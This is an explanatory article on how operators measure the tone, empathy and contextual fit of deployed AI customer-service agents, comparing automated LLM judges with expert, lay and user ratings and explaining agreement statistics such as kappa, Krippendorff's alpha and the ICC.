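# Automated scoring and human review of tone, empathy and contextual appropriateness in deployed AI agents

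## What is being judged, and who or what does the judging?

Companies use AI agents, programs built on large language models, to answer customers, take bookings, collect debts and keep people company. A deployed agent is one that already serves real users. Its operator needs to know whether its answers come across well, as well as whether they are correct, because a customer who gets the right information in the wrong manner may still leave.

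Call centres had this problem with human staff long before language models existed. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes the traditional remedy, in which trained evaluators check calls against a standard list of questions and typically review less than 5% of calls. Software can check every call. Many companies now review their AI agents the same way, with one language model writing the replies, another scoring them, and people reading a small share.

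### Tone, empathy and fit

Suppose a customer writes to her bank that her new card has not arrived, she flies to her father's funeral tomorrow, and she has no other way to pay. The bank's records show that the card will arrive on Thursday, two days after she leaves, and that a virtual card in its app already works.

The agent could answer: "So sorry about your dad, that totally sucks! Plastic one lands Thursday but the virtual card's good to go, woohoo!" This reply is accurate, acknowledges her loss and solves her problem, but its tone is wrong. Or the agent could answer: "Your card will arrive on Thursday. You can use the virtual card in the app today." This is courteous and useful, but it lacks empathy because it ignores the funeral. Or it could write: "I am very sorry about your father. Your card will arrive at your home on Thursday, and you will need to sign for it." This is true, polite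 and kind, but it fails on contextual appropriateness because she will be away by then and the reply doesn't help her.

Tone is the attitude towards the listener that a speaker's choice of words conveys. The idea comes from the literary critic I. A. Richards, who compared tone to social manners, according to UX Magazine's *tone of voice and user experience*. People who build tests need a narrower definition. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well personal assistants remember users' preferences, defines formality as the register an assistant uses while the content and the result of the task stay the same. Evaluators can therefore treat a difference between two replies as one of tone if both tell the customer the same thing and do the same thing for her. The benchmark counts only words addressed to the user. An email that the assistant drafts for somebody else may need a different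 register.

Empathy is harder to define because the word can mean a behavior or a trait. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) defines empathic communication as acknowledging a person's emotions, experiences and perspectives and responding to them sensitively, with the aim of making that person feel understood. It distinguishes this from the trait, which is a capacity to understand what someone else feels. The paper studies only the communication because it argues that ascribing the trait to a language model leads to paradox. There is also a practical reason to judge only the communication, which is that a rater can check in a transcript whether a reply mentions the customer's loss, asks about it or dismisses it, but can't check what the agent understood or felt, if anything. The same is true when the replies come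 from human staff.

Raters can score this by answering written questions. Lend an Ear, one of four sets of questions that Kumar and colleagues compare, has six. Three are about whether a supporter validates the other person's emotions, encourages them to say more, and paraphrases to show understanding. The other three are about whether the supporter avoids giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves, and dismissing the other person's emotions. Lend an Ear is designed for conversations in which one person tells another about a difficulty. A bank would need to change it before using it, since the customer without a card came for advice.

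Contextual appropriateness has no settled definition. Another of the four sets, Empathetic Dialogues, asks whether the responses seemed appropriate to the conversation and on topic, a test that the reply about signing for the card would pass. One practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) turned "appropriate" into "appropriate tone and persona for context", which makes it a matter of tone again. It is more useful to call a reply appropriate when it fits what this person needs at this point, given what they have already said and the facts and rules that apply. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, by Luo and Gao of Meta (2026), gives examples of failures: the agent asks again for details it has already been given, breaks a promise it made a few turns earlier, or carries on regardless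 while customers repeat themselves because they are getting no help. None of these shows up in any single turn. A rater can often judge tone from one reply, but usually needs the whole conversation to judge fit.

### From counting words to automated judges

The oldest automated measures compare a reply with a reference reply that a person wrote. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at sequences of one, two, three and four words and computes, for each length, the share of the reply's sequences that also appear in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the reply is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, mostly computes how much of the reference appears in the reply.

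If the reference reply is "I am sorry for your loss", the reply "I am sorry for your wait" shares five of its six words, four of its five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences with it. Its BLEU score is the fourth root of 1/3, or 0.76 out of 1. "My condolences to you and your family" shares one word and no two-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. The single-word ROUGE score is 0.83 for the reply about waiting and 0.17 for the condolence.

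A customer's message has many more good answers than a sentence has good translations, and most of those answers share few words with any one reference. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe the support agents of Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. They use neither measure because the scores correlate only weakly with human judgement on open-ended, multi-turn dialogue. A live conversation also has no reference reply to compare against.

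Sentiment classifiers need no reference. An engineer trains one on texts that people have labelled, and it assigns each message to a class such as positive, neutral or negative. It takes little enough computing to run on every message from either side. It measures the feeling that the words carry, not whether the message suits its reader. It would probably class the reply with "woohoo" as positive, and it might class a sober condolence as negative because of words like "sorry" and "loss".

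Labels for the customer's messages are also hard to interpret, because most users write curtly as a matter of course. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted the way users address an AI into five classes of politeness, across about 250,000 conversations. It found 81.5% blunt (terse commands with no softening language), 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite and 0.9% rude. A curt message therefore gives an operator very little reason to think that the last reply annoyed the customer.

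An automated judge is a language model that scores an agent's replies from written instructions. A text judge works from a transcript, even when the conversation was spoken, while an audio judge works from the recording. Text judges also differ in how much of the transcript they receive. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which covers 90,000 turns, gives the judge only the user's last message and the reply. It leaves out the rest of the conversation and the agent's instructions so that the judge scores the reply and not the prompt that produced it. That is a sensible design for tone, but the judge can't detect that a question was already asked earlier in the conversation. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) gives the judge a summary of the conversation so far, the customer's question, a reference reply for guidance and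 the reply to be scored.

The judge may also need facts from outside the conversation, such as the delivery date of the card. Luo and Gao keep all such evidence in a single store, because judges with different facts will disagree about the same conversation for no good reason. To be fair to the agent, however, the judge prompt in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instructs the judge to hold the agent only to information it could see. Most judges score only the material they are given, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a newer kind that carries out checks and collects missing evidence before giving a verdict.

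The rubric is the set of written questions and scales that define each score for the judge, human or automated. For email, *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) scores empathy from 1 (cold, with no compromise or concern) through 4 (neutral or mixed) to 7 (warm, accommodating and clearly empathetic). It scores formality separately, from highly informal or blunt to polished and corporate. Call-centre rubrics tend to use yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. These questions don't distinguish a perfunctory apology from a good one, but they avoid disputes over what separates a 5 from a 6. Some rubrics combine two qualities in one score. The customer-service study that supplied summaries had its judge give a single score for "tone and clarity", although a clear reply can be rude.

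The operator then puts the rubric, the transcript and an instruction about the form of the answer into a prompt. The wording of this prompt matters. At Nubank, one judge had to decide whether the agent had properly collected a delivery address for a replacement card, a task much easier to define than judging warmth. With a starter prompt of about 12 lines, the judge penalised agents when nobody needed a new card or when the customer had just confirmed the address on file. It agreed with the labels of Nubank's analysts 69% of the time, below the 78% achievable by always giving the most common answer. A revised prompt of about 80 lines, with definitions and a decision tree, reached 89%. But the test set had only 27 conversations, 30% of the 90 labelled for this judge, so the improvement over always giving the most common answer comes to three conversations.

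Finally, the model returns a score and, usually, a stated reason. Nubank's judge writes a 0 for a pass or a 1 for a failure, followed by a short analysis. Because a language model generates its output in order, an analysis written after the score cannot have influenced it. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues rejected automated judges altogether as an untraceable "black box". *EMPA* (2026), which scores empathy over whole conversations, requires its judge to quote the text directly and explain how each quotation relates to the rubric, so that a reader can check both. It also tells the judge that negative scores are normal, to counter leniency, which is a judge's tendency to score higher than the human reference. It warns the judge about performative empathy, meaning replies that sound caring without engaging with the person's situation.

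### The people who judge

Automated scores depend on human judgment, because people write the rubric and decide whether the results make sense. Researchers measure agreement between judges in several ways, and the level of agreement they find depends on the method and, to a great extent, on which people they ask.

An expert rater is trained in the quality being judged, as clinicians and communication researchers are in empathy. In business, the experts often know the product instead. Nubank had three operations analysts label each conversation and explain their decisions in writing, then used the majority label. Such analysts are well placed to spot a mishandled card replacement, but it is less clear whether they are better than other people at recognising a cold reply.

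Lay raters have no such training. They usually work for a per-task fee on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and score other people's conversations. They are cheaper than experts and far easier to find. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which lay raters on small tasks tended not to read complex guidelines, so adding detail did not make their labels more reliable.

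Only the user knows how the reply felt, and can rate it with a thumbs up or down, a star rating or a short survey. Nubank relies on a transactional net promoter score, which asks people straight after a support contact how likely they are to recommend the service. But a user rating reflects the whole experience, not just the manner of the reply. The bereaved customer might give a low mark to a flawless reply because her card is late. Gupta and colleagues note that an operator can also raise the score by passing frustrated customers to human staff and leaving the agent the easy cases. Luo and Gao regard direct feedback as too sparse, and too dependent on a small group of users, to measure quality across all traffic. One interviewee who worked on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that a thumbs down cannot show which of many possible failures occurred.

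Developers also judge replies, often by feel. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 12 started with informal tests they called "vibe checks". The designer of a creative-writing assistant read its lines aloud, asked whether they sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded scores in a huge spreadsheet. Seventeen practitioners collected user feedback, 15 worked with experts, and only three used a language model as a judge.

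### What companies do in practice

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and gathered 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 people answered the question on evaluation methods. Of these, 23 (74%) reported human checking, 16 (52%) a language model as judge, and 12 (39%) both. The researchers recruited through conferences, online courses and professional networks, so the respondents were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share for human checking could lie anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

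"Human checking" is also a wide category. It covers domain experts, operators and end users who inspect an agent's output, mainly for correctness, as well as an engineer who approves a proposed repair before it is made. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees. The 74% figure is good evidence that people remain involved, but hardly evidence that three-quarters of companies have someone reading for tone or empathy.

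Seven of the 20 teams interviewed ran an automated judge on live output, and all seven paired it with human review. The judge gives each final reply a confidence score. The system accepts replies that score above a preset threshold and sends the rest to a human expert. Experts also check a random share of the confident cases, 5% for example, and developers adjust the agent's instructions based on what the experts find.

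Sending people the low-confidence cases is a form of triage, the use of easily obtained signals to choose which conversations people read. It catches only the problems that the signal detects. A judge that checks for factual errors would pass the reply that ignored the funeral with high confidence, since nothing in it is untrue. Only the random check could send that reply to a human reader.

Luo and Gao describe a different arrangement at Meta. The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. The label stands if they agree; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. The judges they list check for invented facts, skipped procedures, missing data, poor handoffs to staff and similar faults, but none covers tone or empathy. Nubank built an evaluator of customer empathy for an agent that explains credit limits, and the failure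 rate it recorded fell by 11 percentage points relative to the control. But the accuracy figures that Gupta and colleagues publish are for the card-delivery agent, so it is hard to tell how much of that drop a customer would have noticed.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026) has a much larger sample, with 1,340 responses collected over two weeks in November and December 2025. LangChain sells software for evaluating agents and advertises it beneath the results, so it has a commercial interest in presenting evaluation as normal practice. Among organisations that ran evaluations, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used automated judges, while few used BLEU or ROUGE. The figure for automated judges is almost the same as Pan and colleagues' 52%, which is mildly reassuring because the two surveys recruited respondents very differently. The figures for human review may differ because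 of wording, since Pan and colleagues counted users and operators as well as reviewers.

About a third of respondents to LangChain's survey named quality as the main obstacle to putting agents into production. LangChain's definition of quality includes accuracy, relevance, consistency, appropriate tone and adherence to brand or policy guidelines, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents were worried about tone. At the end of 2025, only 44.8% of respondents with agents in production reported evaluating them on live traffic, though that share has probably grown since.

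## How is agreement between automated and human judges measured, and when do the numbers mislead?

A company that uses both an automated judge and human reviewers can compare their scores on the conversations both have rated, to learn whether it can rely on the judge for conversations that nobody reads. Half a dozen statistics are commonly used for this comparison, and they can give very different results for the same judge.

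### The statistics and what they measure

Percentage agreement is the share of conversations that two raters label the same way. It is easy to understand, but it misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a human reviewer and an automated judge read the same 100 conversations, and each flags 5 for cold replies, with no overlap. Their agreement is still 90%, because neither flagged the other 90 conversations.

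Yet the judge flagged none of the replies that the human found cold. If the human is right, the judge's sensitivity (the share of real problems it flags) is zero, and its specificity (the share of problem-free conversations it leaves unflagged) is 90 out of 95, or 95%. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the human 95% of the time, because the prevalence of cold replies (their true share of all conversations) is only 5%.

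Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if they assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they do now. In the example, both would flag a conversation with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, for a total of 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that never flags anything would get a kappa of 0.

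Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 automated judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies for which people had picked the better one or called a tie. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement can hardly explain the whole difference, although the paper attributes it to chance. The 85% leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. For chance alone to reduce 85% to 0.51, chance agreement would have to be 69%, about double what three equally common labels produce.

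On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Quadratic weights penalize each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap counts as 16. Kumar and colleagues use these weights for empathy ratings. The choice of weights matters most when raters differ by small steps. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored how easily people could obtain and run AI models for maps and satellite images. All their disagreements on this score were between adjacent levels. Quadratic kappa was 0.91, and unweighted kappa was lower.

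Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) explains that Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, missing ratings and different penalties for different disagreements. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, whereas alpha pools all the raters' labels. In the example with 100 conversations, the raters disagree on 10%, and two labels drawn at random from the pool of 200 would differ 9.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 10/9.5, which is also about −0.05.

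Rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order. For Spearman's version, one ranks the replies by each rater's scores and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, this is

Spearman's rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of replies. Kendall's version works on pairs:

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

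A tau of 0.8 means that the two raters put 90% of the pairs in the same order.

Rank correlation captures consistency, which is agreement on which replies are better, whatever scores the raters give. Absolute agreement is agreement on the scores themselves. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes in one form for each. Both start by splitting the variation in a table of scores into three parts, which statisticians call mean squares. MSR reflects differences between replies, MSC reflects differences between the raters' averages, and MSE is what remains. With n replies and k raters, the two forms are

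ICC for consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

ICC for absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

The extra term in the second formula grows when one rater consistently scores higher than another, which is why *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports both forms.

Suppose people give five replies average scores of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge adds 0.8 to each, giving 2.8, 3.3, 3.8, 4.3 and 4.8. The order is the same, so both rank correlations are 1. The ICC for consistency is also 1, even though every score is 0.8 too high. The ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.66, which is "moderate" by the thresholds that Badawi and colleagues use. It is calculated as 1.25 / (1.25 + 2 × 1.6 / 5), because MSR is 1.25, MSC is 1.6 and MSE is zero.

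Whether the error matters depends on what the operator does with the scores. This judge is as good as the human panel at choosing the better of two replies. But if the operator sends every reply that scores below 3 to a person, they would send two replies using the human scores and only one using the judge's. Many published comparisons also report the share of scores within one point of the human score, which is 100% for this judge.

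Consistency and rank order often go together, but they differ slightly. If the judge kept the order but compressed its scores into half the range, the rank correlations would stay at 1 and the ICC for consistency would fall to 0.80.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) shows that an automated judge can correlate strongly with human scores and still fail a test based on kappa. Of the 54 judges tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed the kappa test, which compared their kappas with the kappas between people (0.80 on average).

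### Scores that crowd at the top

People who rate a competent agent for courtesy may give nearly every reply a 5, the top score. This ceiling effect leaves little variation in the scores. Kappa, alpha and the ICC all measure disagreement relative to variation in some way, and rank correlation depends on differences between scores, so a few small disagreements can reduce any of these statistics to zero.

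For example, if the human scores ran only from 3 to 4 in equal steps, the judge that adds 0.8 would have an ICC for absolute agreement of 0.33 instead of 0.66, although its error would be the same size.

Kappa can be reported as zero or negative even when raters usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts the reasoning in court rulings, two annotators scored the form of the software's summaries. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. Those figures would fit a set of 28 summaries in which one annotator marked down two and the other marked down four different ones. For one attribute in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters agreed on all 14 models and the reported kappa was 0.00. They must have given every model the same score, since kappa would otherwise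 be 1. When all the scores are the same, the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined.

A low kappa or alpha can also hide real disagreement when most scores are near the top of the scale. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of −0.15 for speech clarity, although the judge came within a point of the human average in 90.9% of sessions. But the human raters' averages differed from each other by as much as 1.11 points.

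Some researchers respond by changing the estimate of chance. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate that shrinks as one label becomes more common, and PABAK fixes it at one half. Both *From Judgments to Issues* and the geospatial study treat Gwet's statistics as more faithful in such cases. Yet for the 100 conversations in which the judge and the human flagged entirely different replies, AC1 is 0.89 and PABAK is 0.80. An operator who saw only those figures would think highly of the judge, even though it missed every reply the human flagged.

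Menzner and Leidner argue that no single correction is right for every task, because agreement that something is absent is worth more in some tasks than in others. When aircraft engineers leave a box on a defect checklist unticked, they have looked for the defect and not found it, so their agreement is valuable. Agreement among annotators that an ambiguous drawing of a rabbit or a duck doesn't show a horse means much less. Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose the main statistic before seeing the results, and publish raw agreement and the prevalence of each label with it.

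For rare faults such as a cold reply, sensitivity and specificity are more useful than any of these coefficients because they measure missed problems and false alarms separately, and an operator usually cares much more about one than the other. Adding deliberately bad replies to the test set widens the spread of scores and usually raises kappa, but it doesn't improve the judge, and the higher kappa doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic.

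### Single conversations and averages

A judge can be poor at finding the conversations that went wrong but good at deciding which of two versions of an agent is better, and an operator might use it for either job.

Researchers measure agreement at two levels. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), which has judges count errors in generated text, measures example-level agreement as the correlation between two judges' counts across individual texts. For system-level agreement, it averages each judge's counts for each of 14 models, then correlates the averages. For AI agents, example-level agreement would be conversation-level agreement.

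Averaging helps because random errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer agent A's replies to agent B's in 70% of conversations, and a judge agrees with them just 60% of the time, with random errors. The judge will choose A in about 54% of conversations (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), and its kappa on single conversations is only 0.17. Over 1,000 conversations, however, it has about a 99% chance of choosing A more often than B.

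*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether this works with real judges. It used 4,000 comparisons among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between replies from two anonymous systems. Five automated judges assessed each comparison twice, with the order of the replies swapped the second time, and contradictory verdicts from the same judge were counted as a tie. The human votes clearly favoured one system in 23 of the 33 pairings in the data.

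| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairings with a clear result that matched the human one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite had low agreement with human votes on single comparisons, but their averaged verdicts put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the human order (tau = 0.89). For 22 of the 23 clear pairings, 25 of their verdicts were enough to identify the system that people preferred, whereas eight pairings needed 50 or more human votes. Part of the low kappa must therefore come from the votes, since each is one user's opinion and users differ.

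But Luna did little better than chance. Even with as many as 100 verdicts per pairing, it failed to settle on the human favourite in 16 of the 23 pairings. More verdicts would not have helped much, because Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems and averaging does not remove a consistent bias. Before the study, Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, in line with earlier research, but the actual median was 0.67. An operator can't assume that a judge with mediocre agreement on single conversations will rank agents well, so it has to check the ranking too.

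The opposite mistake is to treat high system-level agreement as proof that the judge can identify individual bad replies. Badawi and colleagues, for example, average scores over 1,000 conversations before computing the ICC, so each value is calculated from the averages for nine responding models. This is a reasonable way to test whether a judge can compare models, but it does not measure how often the judge is wrong about an individual conversation, which is what an operator needs to know for triage.

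### When more than one label is reasonable

All these statistics compare the judge's label with a human label. Researchers often ask several people for a label and treat the majority choice as the truth. This works badly when the question has more than one fair reading.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could regard several labels as correct. This can happen when the instructions are vague or the rater lacks context. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may think both "yes" and "no" are defensible.

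Ten people might have to judge whether a reply "acknowledges the customer's concern" when it expresses sympathy for her loss but doesn't mention her missing card. All ten might think either answer is reasonable, depending on which concern the question means, but when told to pick one, seven say yes and three say no. For another reply, seven might think only yes is right and three might think only no is right. The recorded labels would be the same for both replies, even though the raters disagree only about the second.

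Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the underlying opinions from such forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers apply. An automated judge may also find that several answers apply but choose a different one from the human raters. If it rates the first reply "no", it is marked wrong, even though all ten people would have accepted "no" as an answer.

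The proposed remedy is to let raters mark every label that could reasonably apply, called a response set. For each label, the measure compares the share of people who would accept it with the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it, then averages the squared differences. A judge scores well if it accepts the labels people accept, whichever label it would pick if forced to choose one.

Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, which include every label a rater would accept. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxic language by response sets and the second worst by forced choice. However, the human raters in these datasets had given only forced choices, so the researchers had to model which other labels the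 raters would have accepted, and they tried a range of assumptions. The 31% is the worst result, and the loss was smaller where they assumed that people seldom saw a second acceptable answer.

Their easiest recommendation is to add a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Where labels already exist, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating for a small subset. In their experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

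### People's agreement as the benchmark

No instrument measures how warm a reply is, so researchers measure how well people agree with each other instead. If people working independently agree much more often than they would by chance, they are probably responding to something the replies have in common. Their level of agreement also indicates how well a judge could reasonably do.

Fixed thresholds for judge reliability ignore how much human experts agree with each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a judge reliable if it has a kappa above 0.6 and agrees with people more than 80% of the time. Kumar and colleagues found that experts' weighted kappa with each other ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across questions about empathy, with a median of 0.58. At that median, the experts themselves would narrowly miss the 0.6 threshold. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 has little room to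 improve if experts reach 0.55, but much more if they reach 0.84.

Kumar and colleagues compare experts with each other one pair at a time, but compare the automated judge with the median of three experts. A median is steadier than any one person's scores because it discards stray ratings. This makes high agreement somewhat easier to reach for the judge than for each expert.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares an LLM judge with each human rater by how well each matches the remaining raters. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have labelled the same 100 replies. The test sets Ana aside and compares how well she and the judge match Ben and Chloe on each reply. It computes the share of replies on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats Ana if its share is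 significantly larger than hers after a deduction from her share for the higher cost of human labels. The test repeats this for Ben and Chloe, correcting for multiple comparisons, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. Three raters and 50 to 100 examples are enough.

That design needs the same people to label everything, which is rare when a company hires lay raters by the task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, and computes alpha. It then replaces one label per item with the judge's and recomputes alpha. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.40, alpha must stay above 0.34 after the replacement.

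Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The figure rises to 47% if each judge uses the prompt that suited it best, but choosing the prompt after seeing the results inflates the figure. Results also varied by task. On a dataset called Loneliness, agreement among people had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of their labels with the best judge's lowered it to 0.61. No judge passed on that dataset with any prompt.

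A pass means little when human raters hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found that a judge that answers at random can pass when alpha among human raters falls below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets in which people chose between AI outputs. A judge can also pass without representing all raters. In their simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups of raters passed easily, however badly it matched the smaller group.

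### Errors that raters share

Agreement, even a judge's agreement with itself, is weak evidence of accuracy when all the ratings could be wrong for the same reason. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, with a reliability above 0.95. Yet it picked the reply in one position about 69% of the time, although every reply appeared in both positions.

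A second or third automated judge adds much less information than its agreement with the others suggests, because judges tend to disagree with humans on the same items. All 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) disagreed with the human reference on the same 38 items in one task, 8 in another and 4 in a third. Independent errors should have produced fewer than one such item per task. Han and Kim found the same pattern with three judges, which all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of comparisons, against an expected 3.5%. Neither result proves that the judges share a bias, because some items are hard for everyone, and if a user voted for the worse reply, all competent judges would disagree with that vote.

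Human reviewers can also share errors. Suppose three reviewers approve the reply that tells the bereaved customer to sign for her card on Thursday, because none of them notices that she will be away. If an automated judge replaces one of them and spots the problem, agreement falls. On replies like this one, a replacement test therefore favors a judge that misses the problem.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every test that relies on human labels. When they simulated a bias shared by people and the judge, their test still passed fewer than 5% of the judges that were less accurate than people, but this result holds only for the kinds of bias they simulated. They could check the test against an answer key in just one of their real datasets, a collection of photographs with known contents. The test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate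 as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

The bank's delivery record would show that the reviewers were wrong about the card. There is no such record of whether a reply sounds warm, so if three reviewers wrongly think it does, the most direct check is to ask the customer.

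## How closely do automated judges match experts on empathy in text?

Two large studies compare automated judges with trained people on empathy, and much of their apparent disagreement disappears when their results are put on the same scale. Kumar and colleagues found that language models judge empathic communication almost as reliably as experts do. Badawi and colleagues found that four models gave much higher empathy scores than clinicians did, and they want such scores validated before they are used in practice.

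### Near-expert agreement on human-written replies

Kumar and colleagues drew 50 conversations from each of four collections, including Reddit posts with their answers and role-played talks about trouble at work. In each conversation, one person describes a difficulty and another person responds. Each collection has its own set of questions, with 21 across the four. Three experts who also co-authored the paper answered them. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who had trained with one of them.

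Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions. Their prompt explained what researchers count as empathic communication and included three examples scored by experts. The three models gave similar results, so the main analysis uses only Gemini's. Kumar and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026.

The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the judge and the experts' median score. For lay raters it was 0.33. The comparison with a median flatters the judge a little. Results for single questions vary far more than these medians suggest:

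| What the question asks about the response | Experts with each other | Judge with experts | Lay raters with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Does it offer practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Does it communicate understanding? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
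| Does it paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Does it show an understanding of the person's feelings (the "Empathy" question)? | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Does it seem appropriate and on topic? | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about things a reader can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed much less about whether a response communicated understanding, which partly depends on guessing what the writer meant and how the other person would take it. The automated judge did well on both, and on understanding it was closer to the median expert than the experts were to each other.

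The judge did worse on the questions in the last three rows, where it was 0.18 to 0.32 below the experts. Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, so a gap of 0.1 means little, but these gaps are larger. Even lay raters matched the experts far better than the judge did on whether a response was appropriate. Dismissive responses may be rare in the sample, which would lower kappa, but the experts read the same responses and still reached 0.49.

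These are the questions an operator would most like to delegate. One response in the study included "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called it dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. Four lay raters each read it differently, as validating, as encouraging the person to say more, as showing understanding and as dismissive. A bank's agent could easily write something similar to a customer whose card is late.

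### Lenient scores for AI-written replies

Badawi and colleagues took 1,000 messages from collections of counselling conversations. Each message had ten replies, one from the original collection and nine from language models instructed to answer as a licensed psychiatrist. Three people with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities without knowing who had written them. Four automated judges did the same: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

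The clinicians' average score for empathy was about 4.0, and the automated judges' averages ranged from 4.57 to 4.78. The judges scored higher than the clinicians by between 0.58 points (o4-mini) and 0.82 points (GPT-4o). The paper prints all the scores for only one conversation, in which the user feels self-conscious and thinks she is fat. The human score for empathy was 3 for seven of the ten replies, while GPT-4o gave nine of the ten a 5.

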